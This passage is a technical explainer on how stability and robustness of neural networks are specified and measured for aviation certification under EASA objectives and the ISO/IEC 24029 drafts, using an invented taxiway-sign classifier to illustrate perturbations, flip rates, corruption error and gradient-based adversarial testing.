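# Robustness and stability metrics for neural networks in certification, and how acceptable levels are set

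## What stability and robustness mean in certification

In certification, a public authority decides whether a product is safe enough to enter service. The authority publishes requirements, and the applicant, the organisation seeking approval, supplies evidence that its product meets them. A means of compliance is a method the authority accepts for showing that a product meets the requirements. In the European Union, the authority for civil aviation is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which has published unusually explicit guidance on products that contain neural networks.

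A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm changes the weights step by step until the function's outputs match a set of examples, such as photographs on which someone has marked the runway. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and EASA does not at this stage accept networks that keep learning in service. EASA's main document on machine learning is Issue 02 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (March 2024).

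Such a function can be unsafe even if its average accuracy is good. A little camera noise can change its output a lot, and retraining on almost the same photographs can produce a network that behaves differently. The applicant therefore has to show stability, meaning that the network's behaviour changes little when its inputs or training change little, and robustness, meaning that its behaviour stays acceptable in adverse conditions.

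### Why conventional software assurance is not enough

Aviation has a mature method for approving software, set out in the standard DO-178C. Developers break the aircraft's requirements down into requirements for each system and then for its software, until each one is detailed enough to program. Reviewers trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to a requirement. Tests check that the software meets its requirements, and coverage measurements show which parts of the code the tests have exercised. The amount of work depends on how serious the effects of a failure could be. Level A applies to software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level D to software whose failure would have minor effects.

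With a trained network, the last link in this chain fails. The code that runs the network is short and repetitive. It multiplies the inputs by weights, adds them up, applies a simple function and passes the results on. A reviewer can check it fairly easily, and a handful of test inputs may exercise nearly all of it. A reviewer therefore learns very little from full code coverage about what the network will do, because that depends on the weights, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. EASA (2026) describes the same difficulty in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, noting that a flow-down of requirements may not fully describe a learned system's behaviour and that the system's performance depends heavily on data.

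Network developers also work differently from the way aviation standards require. They go back and forth between data, training and testing, whereas the standards prescribe phases in a fixed order, with documents at each gate. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) list this mismatch among the recurring obstacles to using AI in aircraft. They also report that developers have fitted machine learning into the existing processes, up to level C, for a few low-criticality systems, including a runway-sign classifier. EASA has provisionally set the same limit. It will initially accept supervised learning (training on labelled examples) only where the items containing the network are below levels A and B, because some means of compliance for the highest levels do not yet exist.

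EASA adds "learning assurance" to the older method. The applicant must show with adequate confidence that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, that the network meets its requirements at a specified level of performance, and that the network generalises, meaning that it also performs well on data not used in training. The definition of learning assurance also includes robustness. The evidence therefore comes less from the code and more from the data, the training process and the trained network's measured behaviour.

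### The operational design domain

Measurements of a network's behaviour are evidence only for the conditions in which they were made. The applicant has to document those conditions as the operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which the network is meant to work. EASA requires a list of operating parameters, each with its range and distribution. For a camera-based network, the list might include weather, time of day, distance to the runway, and sensor properties such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. Ranges can depend on one another; for example, an applicant might allow low light only in clear weather.

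The operational domain is a separate, coarser description that covers the whole system. The ODD for the network inside that system is often narrower, because the applicant may limit the design to conditions where the network performs well enough. In exceptional cases, the ODD can be wider for particular parameters if a wider range improves performance.

Later tests depend on how inputs relate to the operational design domain (ODD). Nominal inputs are the ordinary ones. An edge case has a rare value of one parameter, and a corner case has rare values of several at once. Both are inside the ODD. Out-of-distribution inputs come from a different distribution than the training data, but they can still lie inside the ODD. For example, an image can satisfy every documented range and still be unlike anything in the training set, perhaps because the applicant overlooked a parameter that matters.

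If an applicant draws the ODD too narrowly, the tests will be easy to pass but the product will be of little use, and a carelessly drawn ODD will produce evidence that does not cover the conditions the product meets in flight. mefby's unsigned essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) reports that EASA's newer draft guidance describes the two domains together as a "proxy" for traceability. When nobody can trace an output to a rule, the applicant can at least show that the output arose within declared limits.

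### Three kinds of stability, and robustness

A network that estimates the runway's position in pictures taken from an approaching aircraft can illustrate all four terms. One of EASA's worked use cases is a visual landing guidance system of this kind.

**Learning-algorithm stability** means that the trained model changes little when its training changes little. If the developer replaces one per cent of the photographs and retrains, the new network should place the runway almost exactly where the old one did. EASA's glossary mentions only perturbations of the training data, but its guidance on the corresponding objective also includes variation from the random starting values of the weights, the optimisation method and the tuning of the training settings.

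**Trained-model stability** concerns a single network whose weights no longer change. Slight noise on the camera image should shift the estimated position only slightly. EASA's definition is a formula:

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

Here x is an input, x′ the same input after a disturbance, and f the network. The double bars denote distance. If the disturbance is smaller than δ, the output must change by less than ε.

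**Inference-model stability** is the same property in the network after the developer converts it to run on the onboard computer. The conversion may, for instance, replace the training computer's arithmetic with a coarser fixed-point format. If camera noise barely changed the original network's estimate, it should also barely change the converted network's.

**Robustness** is acceptable behaviour in adverse conditions, such as when snow hides the runway markings, the camera delivers a kind of image missing from the training data, or someone has painted a pattern on the ground that misleads the network. The output may well get worse in such cases, but the network is still robust if the output stays within the limits that the applicant has set for them.

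The formula for trained-model stability does not refer to the correct answer, so a network that reports the same runway position for every image satisfies it perfectly. Stability results are therefore useful only alongside accuracy results, which EASA requires under a separate objective. The formula also does not specify how to measure distance. A faint haze over a whole image and a bright spot in one corner can be equally large by one measure and very different in size by another.

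Networks that choose between options raise a further problem. The best-studied example in aviation is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft that advises turns away from approaching traffic. Its table of precomputed advice is too large for current avionics, so researchers have trained small networks to reproduce it. Several studies of stability and robustness use these networks as a test case because the table supplies a reference answer for every entry.

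Such a network gives each possible turn a score and issues the turn with the highest score. If "weak left" has 0.51 and "weak right" 0.49, lowering the first by 0.02 and raising the second by 0.02 reverses the advice. A limit ε on how much the scores may change therefore doesn't guarantee that the decision stays the same. The applicant also can't require an unchanged decision everywhere, because the correct advice switches from left to right at some position of the other aircraft, and arbitrarily small changes near that position should change the output. The applicant has to state whether the limit applies to the scores or the decision, and how to treat inputs close to such a switch.

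### The objectives that create the task

EASA states its expectations as numbered objectives. Those beginning with LM cover learning management, and those beginning with IMP cover implementation on the target hardware. Six objectives govern stability and robustness. The last column gives their new numbers in Proposed Issue 03, the draft successor to Issue 02, where Christensen and colleagues have mapped them.

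| Issue 02 | What the applicant must do | Conditions that EASA names | Proposed Issue 03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-02 | Specify metrics for robustness and stability, with acceptable levels | Perturbations representative of the ODD, for the stability metrics | No number given |
| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm | Replaced data points, noise, labelling errors, random initialisation, optimisation and tuning | No number given |
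| LM-12 | Verify the stability of the trained model over the whole ODD | Input fluctuations such as sensor noise, in nominal, edge and corner cases and at singular points | SU-LM-12 |
| LM-13 | Verify the robustness of the trained model | Singular points, edge and corner cases, out-of-distribution and adversarial cases | SU-LM-13 |
| IMP-09 | Verify the stability of the inference model | As for LM-12 | SU-IMP-07 |
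| IMP-10 | Verify the robustness of the inference model | Edge or corner cases and out-of-distribution cases | SU-IMP-07 |

A singular point is one where the function is not well behaved, for example where it has no derivative. In most machine learning research, "adversarial" refers to inputs that an attacker has constructed. EASA uses the word more broadly, to include any case that does not follow from the requirements but may still affect the expected behaviour.

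Everything else depends on LM-02, which is part of the preparation for training. The applicant writes the metrics and their acceptable levels into the planning documents and later compares the results with them. EASA gives no numbers for these levels. It leaves each applicant to set and record them, and notes that suitable values usually vary with the application. A common figure seems unlikely to work, because different systems make different kinds of error. An error in a runway's position can be measured in pixels or metres, but another of EASA's use cases is a system that suggests radio frequencies to the pilot, and each suggestion is either right or wrong. The limits for these two systems could not share a unit.

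The only stated limit on the applicant's freedom is that, for stability, the size of the perturbation must represent the ODD. In the formula, the operating conditions determine δ, and the applicant has to justify ε. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that EASA also does not prescribe tools or processes for meeting its objectives. An applicant can therefore satisfy the wording of LM-02 with a metric that makes the network look better than it is, and the authority's reviewers are responsible for noticing this.

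Edge and corner cases appear under both stability and robustness, but the two tests use them differently. For LM-12, the tester takes a picture of a runway in fog, adds a little sensor noise and checks how far the output moves. For LM-13, the tester checks whether the output for the foggy picture is good enough. A network can pass either test and fail the other. Its output may be consistently wrong in fog, or it may be right on most foggy pictures but change erratically when noise is added.

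LM-12 is the most demanding of the six in scope, since the applicant must cover the whole ODD and a later objective, LM-16, requires confirmation of that coverage. Tests can sample only a finite number of inputs. Formal methods could in principle do more, because they mathematically prove a property for every input in a region. EASA calls them promising for LM-13 but finds that, in the current state of research, they appear limited to local evaluations. The applicant must therefore argue from proofs about the neighbourhoods of a few inputs to a claim about the whole ODD.

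If an applicant buys a ready-made trained model, LM-02 does not apply, and the applicant may rely on the supplier's documentation for LM-11 if it is sufficient. The applicant must still verify the inference model under IMP-09 and IMP-10. In any case, the applicant must capture general safety and performance requirements for the part that contains the model, and the limits for that verification presumably have to come from those requirements.

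### The same words in the ISO draft

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) uses both terms differently from EASA in ISO/IEC 24029-3, its draft standard on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. The draft defines stability as the ability "to produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input" and robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances. It treats robustness as a general goal that covers several related properties, including stability, whereas EASA's objectives treat the two as separate.

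ISO and EASA use different terms for sensor noise. In one of ISO's examples, a recogniser of German speech, noise from a poor microphone is a matter of "in-domain robustness". Under EASA's objectives, sensor noise is a matter of stability, and the evidence would go under LM-12 or IMP-09. The two vocabularies agree better on unfamiliar inputs. Giving Austrian German to a recogniser built for the German of Germany tests out-of-distribution robustness in ISO's terms and would fall under LM-13 in EASA's scheme.

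ISO's definition of stability is also stricter than EASA's, because it requires an "invariant" output where EASA allows changes up to ε. A runway estimate that moves by a tenth of a pixel under noise is not strictly stable in ISO's sense, though the change may be well below EASA's ε. Elsewhere, the ISO draft does allow robust behaviour to mean an output that changes within a given limit. ISO's definition of stability covers only perturbations of the input, so it has no counterpart to EASA's learning-algorithm stability.

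EASA also uses "robustness" in both a broad and a narrow sense. Its glossary defines the term broadly, as maintaining performance under all foreseeable conditions, which is close to ISO's wording. It then divides the objectives into generalisation and "robustness in adverse conditions", and LM-13 and IMP-10 concern only the adverse conditions. An applicant who submits a test report written to the ISO draft should therefore sort the results by what the testers did to the network rather than by the report's headings. The ISO draft also requires a documented justification for thresholds.

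### The state of the guidance in December 2026

None of these objectives is a legal requirement in itself. EASA describes Issue 02 as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, and warns that following it does not guarantee approval. However, EASA can apply the material to an individual project, for example through a Certification Review Item, a formal record of a point that the agency and the applicant must settle.

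EASA is developing binding material under rulemaking task RMT.0742. It published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA's summary describes a new set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. This first proposal is generic, and a second is to add the framework to the rules for individual aviation domains. EASA expects in its terms of reference to amend all related certification specifications. The announcement, reprinted by Avionics and Testing Innovations as *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, gave 2026 as the date for the second proposal. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but that EASA had not yet published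 its responses or the domain-specific proposal.

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. It also extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. EASA's document page lists the text as "Proposed Issue 3", so its numbering may still change.

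The renumbering has a limited effect on the stability and robustness objectives. Christensen and colleagues found that the two objectives for the trained model each have one counterpart in the new text, while those for the inference model merge into SU-IMP-07. They kept Issue 02 as their main reference because the new text was still subject to change. Applicants planning a project now have the same reason to use Issue 02, and they can record both sets of numbers in their plans.

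More detailed means of compliance may come from industry. In Issue 02, EASA expects to complete its own means of compliance with the help of research projects and standards. One of these standards, ED-324, comes from a joint group of EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, and its American counterpart, SAE. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gives December 2026 as the target date for ED-324.

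## Specifying the perturbations and the required response

Stability and robustness claims are meaningful only for particular disturbances of particular sizes. Before choosing a metric, the applicant has to specify which input changes the network must tolerate and how its output may change in response. The same network can pass or fail depending on these choices, so reviewers have as much reason to examine the specification as the test results.

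### From operating conditions to a list of perturbations

The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 describes two ways to build the list of disturbances. The top-down route starts with the intended domain and divides it into conditions. For a self-driving car, these might be weather, lighting and road conditions, each of which suggests disturbances such as glare or rain on the lens. ISO recommends this route at the start of a project and asks for the type, variability and intensity of each disturbance, with a justification. The bottom-up route starts with field recordings and failures and uses them to identify conditions that nobody had listed. It becomes useful during development, when there are data to examine.

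In aviation, the top-down route begins with the ODD. Werner proposes writing the ODD as a table with four groups of rows: fixed scenery, the environment, moving elements (including the aircraft itself) and operating parameters that come from other parts of the system. Each row gives the range and distribution that EASA requires and, where possible, the sensor that produces the data. Naming the sensor is useful because noise and blur often come from the sensor rather than the scene. Any condition missing from the table is assumed to have no effect on the system, and the applicant must validate that assumption.

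Each route can miss some conditions. Some airport signs use LEDs that flicker too fast for the eye to see, and a camera with a short exposure can capture them while they are off. An engineer who divides "lighting" into sun, cloud and dusk could easily overlook this, while an afternoon of recordings might reveal it. But recordings made in summer contain no snow. If developers discover a new risk, ISO requires them to set a new threshold and document the justification for it. A dated record of such additions helps show that the applicant did not tailor the list to the results.

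### An invented example: reading taxiway signs

The following example and its numbers are invented. A camera on an airliner supplies 10 frames per second while the aircraft taxis in daylight. Separate software finds the sign in each frame and cuts out a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The network assigns the image to one of 20 sign classes, such as "A" or "A with a left arrow", or to an additional "unreadable" class. A cockpit display shows the result to the pilots, who remain responsible for finding their way. When the aircraft taxis at 10 metres per second, a sign that is legible from 50 metres down to 10 metres away is legible in about 40 frames.

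The applicant specifies three perturbations of an image x:

| Perturbation | Formula | Range | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | x′ = a·x | a from 0.8 to 1.2 | Exposure errors in recordings |
| Sensor noise | x′ = x + η, with each ηᵢ drawn from a normal distribution | Standard deviation σ = 0.02 | Laboratory measurement of the camera |
| Rotation | x′ = R(x, φ) | φ from −3° to 3° | Tolerances of camera, aircraft and sign |

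Here η is a random image with an independent value ηᵢ for each pixel, and R rotates the image by the angle φ. Values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1, as in a real camera.

### Justifying the magnitudes

EASA ties the size of the perturbation, δ, to the ODD because an applicant who could choose δ freely would always pass. The scores of an ordinary neural network are continuous functions of its input, so the network can meet any limit ε on the output if δ is small enough. Too large a δ is also harmful, because a network trained not to respond to large changes may fail to distinguish between signs.

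**Brightness.** Daylight varies far more than 20% between an overcast sky and full sun, but the camera's exposure control removes most of this variation, and the test images already include dull and bright days. The perturbation only has to cover the remaining short-term error around each image. Engineers could measure this error by filming signs while clouds pass and comparing each frame with the exposure target. If 99.9% of frames are within 17%, a limit of 20% leaves room for dirt on the lens. "Representative" could mean typical or extreme, and EASA does not specify a percentile, so the applicant should state which one it used.

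The applicant must also state whether the 20% refers to light or to pixel values. Many cameras compress bright values before storing an image. With a common compression curve, 20% more light raises pixel values by only about 9%.

**Sensor noise.** Engineers can film an evenly lit grey card at the highest temperature and camera gain that the ODD permits, and calculate the standard deviation of each pixel's value between frames. If this is 1.6% of full scale, specifying 2% allows for ageing. They have to specify the 2% as a standard deviation, not a maximum, because about a third of pixels will deviate by more than that. The recorded test images also contain noise. If it amounts to 1%, adding 2% gives a total of √(0.01² + 0.02²), or about 2.2%, because the variances of independent noise add.

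Suppose the image of a sign can be rotated by 0.5° because of how the camera is mounted, 1.5° because the aircraft rolls while taxiing, and 1° because the sign leans. These add up to 3°. Engineers often combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which here gives only 1.9°. The plain sum is safer because the mounting error and the sign's lean persist from one pass to the next, so an unlucky aircraft would meet the bad combination repeatedly.

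### Norm balls, transformations and noise

Most research on robustness describes perturbations with norm balls. A norm ball contains every input within a certain distance ε of x. The two usual distances are:

L∞: maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

L2: √(Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²) ≤ ε

The L∞ ball allows every pixel to change by up to ε, independently of the others. The L2 ball limits the total change, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest barely change. Both are convenient for calculation, but neither matches the disturbances in the sign example well.

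An L∞ ball of radius 0.02 contains practically none of the images that a camera with 2% sensor noise will produce, because about 1,300 of the 4,096 pixels in a typical noisy image change by more than 0.02. The radius has to be about 0.094 to include 99% of the images, but a ball of that size also contains patterns that random noise almost never creates, such as a uniform darkening along one stroke of a letter. The L2 ball has a similar problem. The noise has an L2 length of about 0.02 × √4,096 = 1.28, but a ball of that radius also includes an image in which only a patch of 10 by 10 pixels changes, each by 0.128.

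The L∞ distance suits rotation even less well. Rotating an image by 3° moves a point that is 32 pixels from the centre by about 1.7 pixels. A pixel at the edge of a letter can therefore change to background, so the L∞ distance can equal the full contrast of the sign even though a person would hardly notice the difference.

An L∞ ball of radius 0.2 contains every brightness change of up to 20%, but it can also contain an image in which the sign is blank. For example, if a hazy image has letters at 0.6 and background at 0.3, lowering the letters by 0.15 and raising the background by 0.15 produces uniform grey. No network could read the result, so it would be a mistake for the specification to require it.

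A parametric transformation avoids this by changing the image only through a few physical quantities. The set of permitted images is

P(x) = {T(x, θ) : θ in Θ}

where T is the transformation, θ its setting (such as a brightness factor or an angle) and Θ the permitted range. The set is much smaller than a ball and easier to connect to the ODD, but it covers only the effects that T models. Norm balls remain useful when the applicant cannot predict the form of a disturbance, for example because an attacker would choose it.

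Normally distributed noise is unbounded, so a requirement covering every possible noise pattern would be impossible to meet. The applicant can instead cut the distribution off at a stated value or limit the probability of an unacceptable output.

Other disturbances, such as snow that hides some parts of a sign and brightens others, have no simple formula, so the applicant can define them with data. ISO distinguishes between pairs of inputs that differ only in the disturbance, such as images of the same sign before and after snowfall, and separate collections of normal and disturbed inputs. Pairs isolate the effect better but are harder to obtain.

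All these definitions describe changes around one image at a time. ISO/IEC 24029-2, a standard on formal methods (ISO, 2023), calls such properties local and warns that a guarantee for one test sample does not extend to others. Global properties hold for all possible inputs. They are easier to define when each input has a physical meaning, as in collision avoidance, because the applicant can state valid ranges for quantities such as distance and speed. The applicant cannot specify what counts as an image of a taxiway sign with similar ranges of pixel values.

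### Combined perturbations

Perturbations can occur together, as when an aircraft rolls while a cloud passes and the camera is hot. The ISO draft therefore requires tests of meaningful combinations as well as separate tests of each perturbation wherever possible. Suppose the correct sign leads the runner-up by 0.30 in the network's scores. At their worst, the brightness change reduces this lead by 0.12, the rotation by 0.11 and the noise by 0.10. The network passes each separate test. If the effects add up, it also passes every test of two perturbations, but all three together reduce the lead by 0.33 and change the decision. In practice, the combined effect can be larger or smaller than the sum.

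EASA asks applicants to evaluate the trained model's performance with coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters, which is a practical compromise. Twelve parameters at four levels each give almost 17 million full combinations but only 1,056 pairs of values, and one test can cover many pairs. For stability, the applicant must cover the whole ODD, so testing pairs may not be enough because it can leave most full combinations untested.

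The ODD also helps decide which combinations to test. If it allows low light only in clear weather, the applicant can leave out dusk with fog. Other conditions tend to occur together. In poor light the camera raises its gain, which also raises the noise, so tests that sample brightness and noise independently will contain too few images that are both dim and noisy.

The order of the steps matters too. In the real system, the rotation happens in front of the lens and the noise arises in the sensor behind it. The simulation should therefore rotate first, then change the brightness and add the noise last:

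x′ = a·R(x, φ) + η

If the tester adds the noise before rotating the image, the rotation software blends neighbouring pixels and can halve the noise in places. The test is then easier than specified.

### What the output must do

ISO names four kinds of property that an applicant can require.

**Stability** requires the output to stay the same. For a classifier with a score for each class, the condition is

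argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x) for every x′ in P(x)

where argmax picks the class with the highest score. ISO recommends stability criteria for networks that make decisions. The applicant can ask whether the decision holds over a given range, or look for the largest range over which it holds. For noise without an outer limit, the condition becomes a limit p on a probability:

Pr[argmax f(x + η) ≠ argmax f(x)] ≤ p

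Requiring the output to stay the same makes sense only if the perturbation leaves the correct answer unchanged. The ISO draft mentions invariance to rotations and symmetries as a possible test for images, but requiring it for taxiway signs could be dangerous. A mirror image turns a left arrow into a right arrow, a 45° turn makes a diagonal arrow horizontal, and a 6 becomes a 9 when upside down. One precaution is to show people the most strongly perturbed images without the originals and ask them to read the signs. If their reading of an image differs from its original label, the perturbation range is too wide or the original image was already close to illegible.

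**Sensitivity** concerns how much the output changes. The applicant can set a limit:

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x′ in P(x)

EASA defines the stability of a trained model as a bound on the change in its output, so EASA's "stability" is closer to what ISO calls sensitivity. Such a bound suits networks that estimate a quantity, such as the position of a runway. It can also apply to a classifier's confidence, which matters if the display hides readings below a certain confidence.

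**Relevance** concerns the reasons for an output. ISO defines it as a ranking of the inputs by their influence on the output, and there is no single formula for an acceptable ranking. If the network recognises sign "B" at one airport by the hangar behind it, its answers may be correct and stable until someone repaints the hangar. The usual techniques produce a map of the influential pixels in one image, which a person then judges. According to the ISO draft, such maps can vary widely between inputs and a person's judgement of them is subjective, so a few convincing maps are weak evidence about the whole ODD.

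**Reachability** concerns the states that a system can enter when the network acts repeatedly. If s(t) is the state at step t, o(s) what the sensors measure in state s, g the response of the environment and U the set of unacceptable states, the requirement is

s(t+1) = g(s(t), f(o(s(t)))), with s(t) never in U

for every permitted starting state and every step up to a chosen time. In collision avoidance, U would contain the states in which two aircraft are too close. Random sampling can miss a rare sequence that leads to U. The ISO draft therefore limits statistical methods to cases where the output space has few dimensions and the tester can run enough sequences.

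A similar question arises for the sign classifier's display, although the classifier does not steer the aircraft. Suppose the display adopts a new reading only after five consecutive frames agree, which takes half a second. Noise changes with every frame, so it will rarely cause the same error in five consecutive frames. A leaning sign looks rotated in all 40 frames and can cause the same error in each. The applicant should therefore specify one requirement for single frames and another for whole encounters with a sign.

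The applicant also has to decide how to count "unreadable" answers. Under the ISO draft, a system can be robust through organisational measures, such as detecting a disturbance and handing over to an operator. In the example, "unreadable" prompts the pilots to read the sign themselves, which is much safer than showing them a wrong letter. But a network that always answered "unreadable" would never show a wrong sign, so the applicant needs a separate limit on how often the network gives that answer.

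### Choosing the starting images

A perturbation also needs an image to act on, and 3° of rotation may be harmless at noon but not in low sun. EASA's categories help the applicant choose:

| Case | Meaning | Taxiway-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD, with no rare values or other peculiarities | A clean sign at noon |
| Edge | A rare value of one ODD parameter | A sign in very low sun |
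| Corner | Rare values of at least two parameters at once | A sign in very low sun and heavy rain |
| Singular point | The function is undefined or not well behaved | An image for which "A" and "B" have equal scores |
| Out of distribution | From a different distribution than the training data | A sign at an airport with an unfamiliar typeface |
| Adversarial | Not based on the requirements, but may affect the behaviour | A sign with a misleading light pattern projected on it |

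An outlier is outside the range of at least one ODD parameter, such as a sign at night when the ODD covers only daylight. EASA calls an input a "novelty" if it falls within the documented ranges only because the applicant overlooked a parameter. The flickering LED signs could be an example, and adding a parameter to the ODD may fix the problem. An inlier is a data error that looks valid, such as a temperature recorded in the wrong unit. Testers should remove inliers before they measure anything.

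The categories overlap. EASA defines edge cases by the distribution in the ODD but out-of-distribution cases by the training data, so a low-sun image is both if the training set has no such images. The distribution can also change without any new kind of image. If arrows appear on a tenth of the training signs but on most signs at a new airport, the network's overall accuracy may change. The ISO draft counts robustness to adversarial inputs as part of in-domain robustness, while EASA lists these inputs separately. The applicant needs a written rule for assigning each image to a category, or it could move a failed test to a category with a more lenient limit.

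EASA does not say how uncommon a "rare" value must be. Suppose the applicant chooses one frame in a hundred. If two such conditions are independent, they coincide in one frame in 10,000, and a random test set of 20,000 images will contain about two examples. The applicant therefore has to collect or create corner cases deliberately. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable*, the report of a two-year research project on the approval of machine learning, covers corner cases along with the completeness and representativeness of data, and offers a grid for selecting methods. Once a test set contains extra corner cases, its average score no longer estimates performance in ordinary service, so the applicant has to report the categories separately or weight them by how often they occur.

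## Measuring stability and robustness by testing

Once the perturbations are specified, the basic procedure is to run the fixed network on ordinary inputs, run it again on perturbed versions and compare the results. Metrics differ in what they compare and in how the tester picks the perturbed inputs. Randomly chosen inputs show how the network usually behaves, while a deliberate search for failures gives a better idea of how badly it can perform.

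### Performance drop and flip rate

The performance drop is the difference between the network's score on normal data and its score on perturbed data:

D = S(normal) − S(perturbed)

S can be any score that suits the task, such as accuracy for a classifier. The inputs in the two sets do not have to be paired. ISO considers the method especially useful for out-of-distribution robustness.

The flip rate is the share of individual outputs that change:

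F = (inputs with argmax f(x′) ≠ argmax f(x)) / (all inputs tested)

The test requires the original of each perturbed input but no labels, because the tester compares the network's answers on both inputs. An applicant could therefore measure how often the answer flips on a large set of unlabelled taxiway recordings. For a network that estimates a quantity, the tester counts the outputs that change by more than ε.

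The two metrics can give very different impressions. Suppose the taxiway-sign network from the invented example reads 950 of 1,000 signs correctly, and 940 after the tester adds noise. Accuracy falls from 95% to 94%, a drop of one point. Anything between 10 and 110 changed outputs could produce that result:

| Change in the output | Fewest flips | Most flips |
|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong | 10 | 60 |
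| Wrong to right | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 10 (1%) | 110 (11%) |

An output that is right both times cannot have changed. Every changed output was therefore wrong before the noise (50 images) or after it (60 images), which allows at most 110. If e and e′ are the error rates before and after, then

|e′ − e| ≤ F ≤ e + e′

as long as the perturbation leaves the correct answers unchanged.

With 110 flips, noise that the specification treats as normal changes the reading of one sign in nine. The drop in accuracy does not show this because 50 lucky corrections cancel most of the 60 new errors. The drop also has a standard error of about one point, so a test on another 1,000 signs might show no drop. With only 10 flips, the standard error would be 0.3 points.

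The flip rate depends on how many perturbations the tester tries per image. If 1% of noise patterns change the reading of a sign, a single try has a 1% chance of revealing this, while 100 tries have a 63% chance. The applicant therefore has to state the number of tries and whether one flip among them counts against the image. Estimating very small failure probabilities requires special sampling methods, because ordinary random tests would almost never produce a failure.

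### Corruption error

Testers often apply several types of perturbation at several severities and average the error rates. With C types and S severities, the mean corruption error is

mCE = (1 / CS) · Σ E(c, s), summed over every type c and severity s

where E(c, s) is the error rate for one combination. A well-known test set of this kind, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, at five severities to everyday photographs. For the taxiway signs, the error rates might look like this (again with invented numbers):

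| Perturbation | Mild | Medium | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Sensor noise | 5% | 7% | 9% |
| Rotation | 6% | 10% | 37% |

The mean error rate is 10%, so a limit of 12% on the mean would let the network pass although it misreads more than a third of the fully rotated signs. The tester can also lower the mean to 8.75% without changing the network, by adding a column of very mild perturbations with 5% errors. The ISO draft requires comparing results with the respective threshold in each part of the domain, so the applicant needs a limit for each cell, or at least for each row, and can report the mean as extra information.

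Researchers usually divide the errors for each corruption type by those of an older reference network before averaging. This stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the result, but the score only ranks networks against one another, so a value of 0.6 does not show how many signs the network misreads.

Plotting the score against severity avoids some of these problems. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP project, describes this as the usual approach, in which the tester finds the severity at which performance becomes inadequate and then asks an expert whether such inputs are still realistic. This order is risky for certification because an expert who already knows where the network fails may be tempted to call those inputs unrealistic. It would be better to ask for that judgement before the test.

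### Searching for failures with gradients

Testing with random perturbations can badly underestimate the worst case. In a simplified network, for example, a change to any of the 4,096 pixels might alter the correct sign's lead over the runner-up by 0.01 times that change, upwards for some pixels and downwards for others. If the tester changes every pixel by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel and the lead typically moves by 0.0064. If the tester chooses every direction to reduce the lead, it falls by 0.41, which is 64 times as much and enough to overturn a lead of 0.30.

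An attack finds these directions with the network's gradient, the list of slopes that shows how the output responds to a small change in each pixel. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image:

1. Choose a loss, a number that rises as the output moves away from the correct answer.
2. Calculate the slope of the loss for each pixel. Its sign shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel makes matters worse.
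3. Move every pixel a small step in the harmful direction.
4. Pull back any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value or outside the valid range.
5. Repeat until the decision changes or the permitted number of steps runs out, then perhaps start again from a random point inside the ball.

In symbols, one round is

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)))

where y is the correct answer, α the step size and "clip" the correction in step 4. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller ones and is usually much stronger. The ISO draft names both as ways to measure adversarial robustness.

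**Accuracy under attack** at size ε is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. ISO expresses the same result as a misclassification rate at a fixed maximum perturbation. **The smallest perturbation found** for an input is the shortest distance at which an attack changed the network's decision. The tester finds it by repeating the attack with different values of ε, or by using an attack that minimises the size directly. The average of these distances is of little use for safety, because a few very stable images can raise it. The lowest one or five per cent are more informative.

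A successful attack is conclusive because anyone can run the image it found through the network and see the error, but a failed attack shows only that one search found no such image. The search follows the gradient and can get stuck at a local maximum when a higher one lies elsewhere in the ball, or it can stop too early. Measured accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and the smallest perturbation found is an upper limit on the distance to the nearest failure. Only a proof that covers the whole region can supply the lower limit. Applicants also have an incentive to use weaker attacks, because these produce better scores.

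For disturbances with few parameters, an applicant can search for failures without gradients. Combining brightness factors from 0.8 to 1.2 in steps of 0.01 with angles from −3° to 3° in steps of 0.1° gives 2,501 versions of each sign image. The applicant can test them all, although failures could still lie between the grid points. These versions are closer to the conditions in the ODD than the images an L∞ attack produces.

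### Gradient masking and stronger attacks

An attack can also fail because the slopes it uses are hidden, an effect called gradient masking. Suppose a developer rounds every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the calculated slope is zero and the attack does not move. The network then appears perfectly robust, but a slightly larger change can still push many pixels over a rounding boundary, and the right combination of pixels may change the decision.

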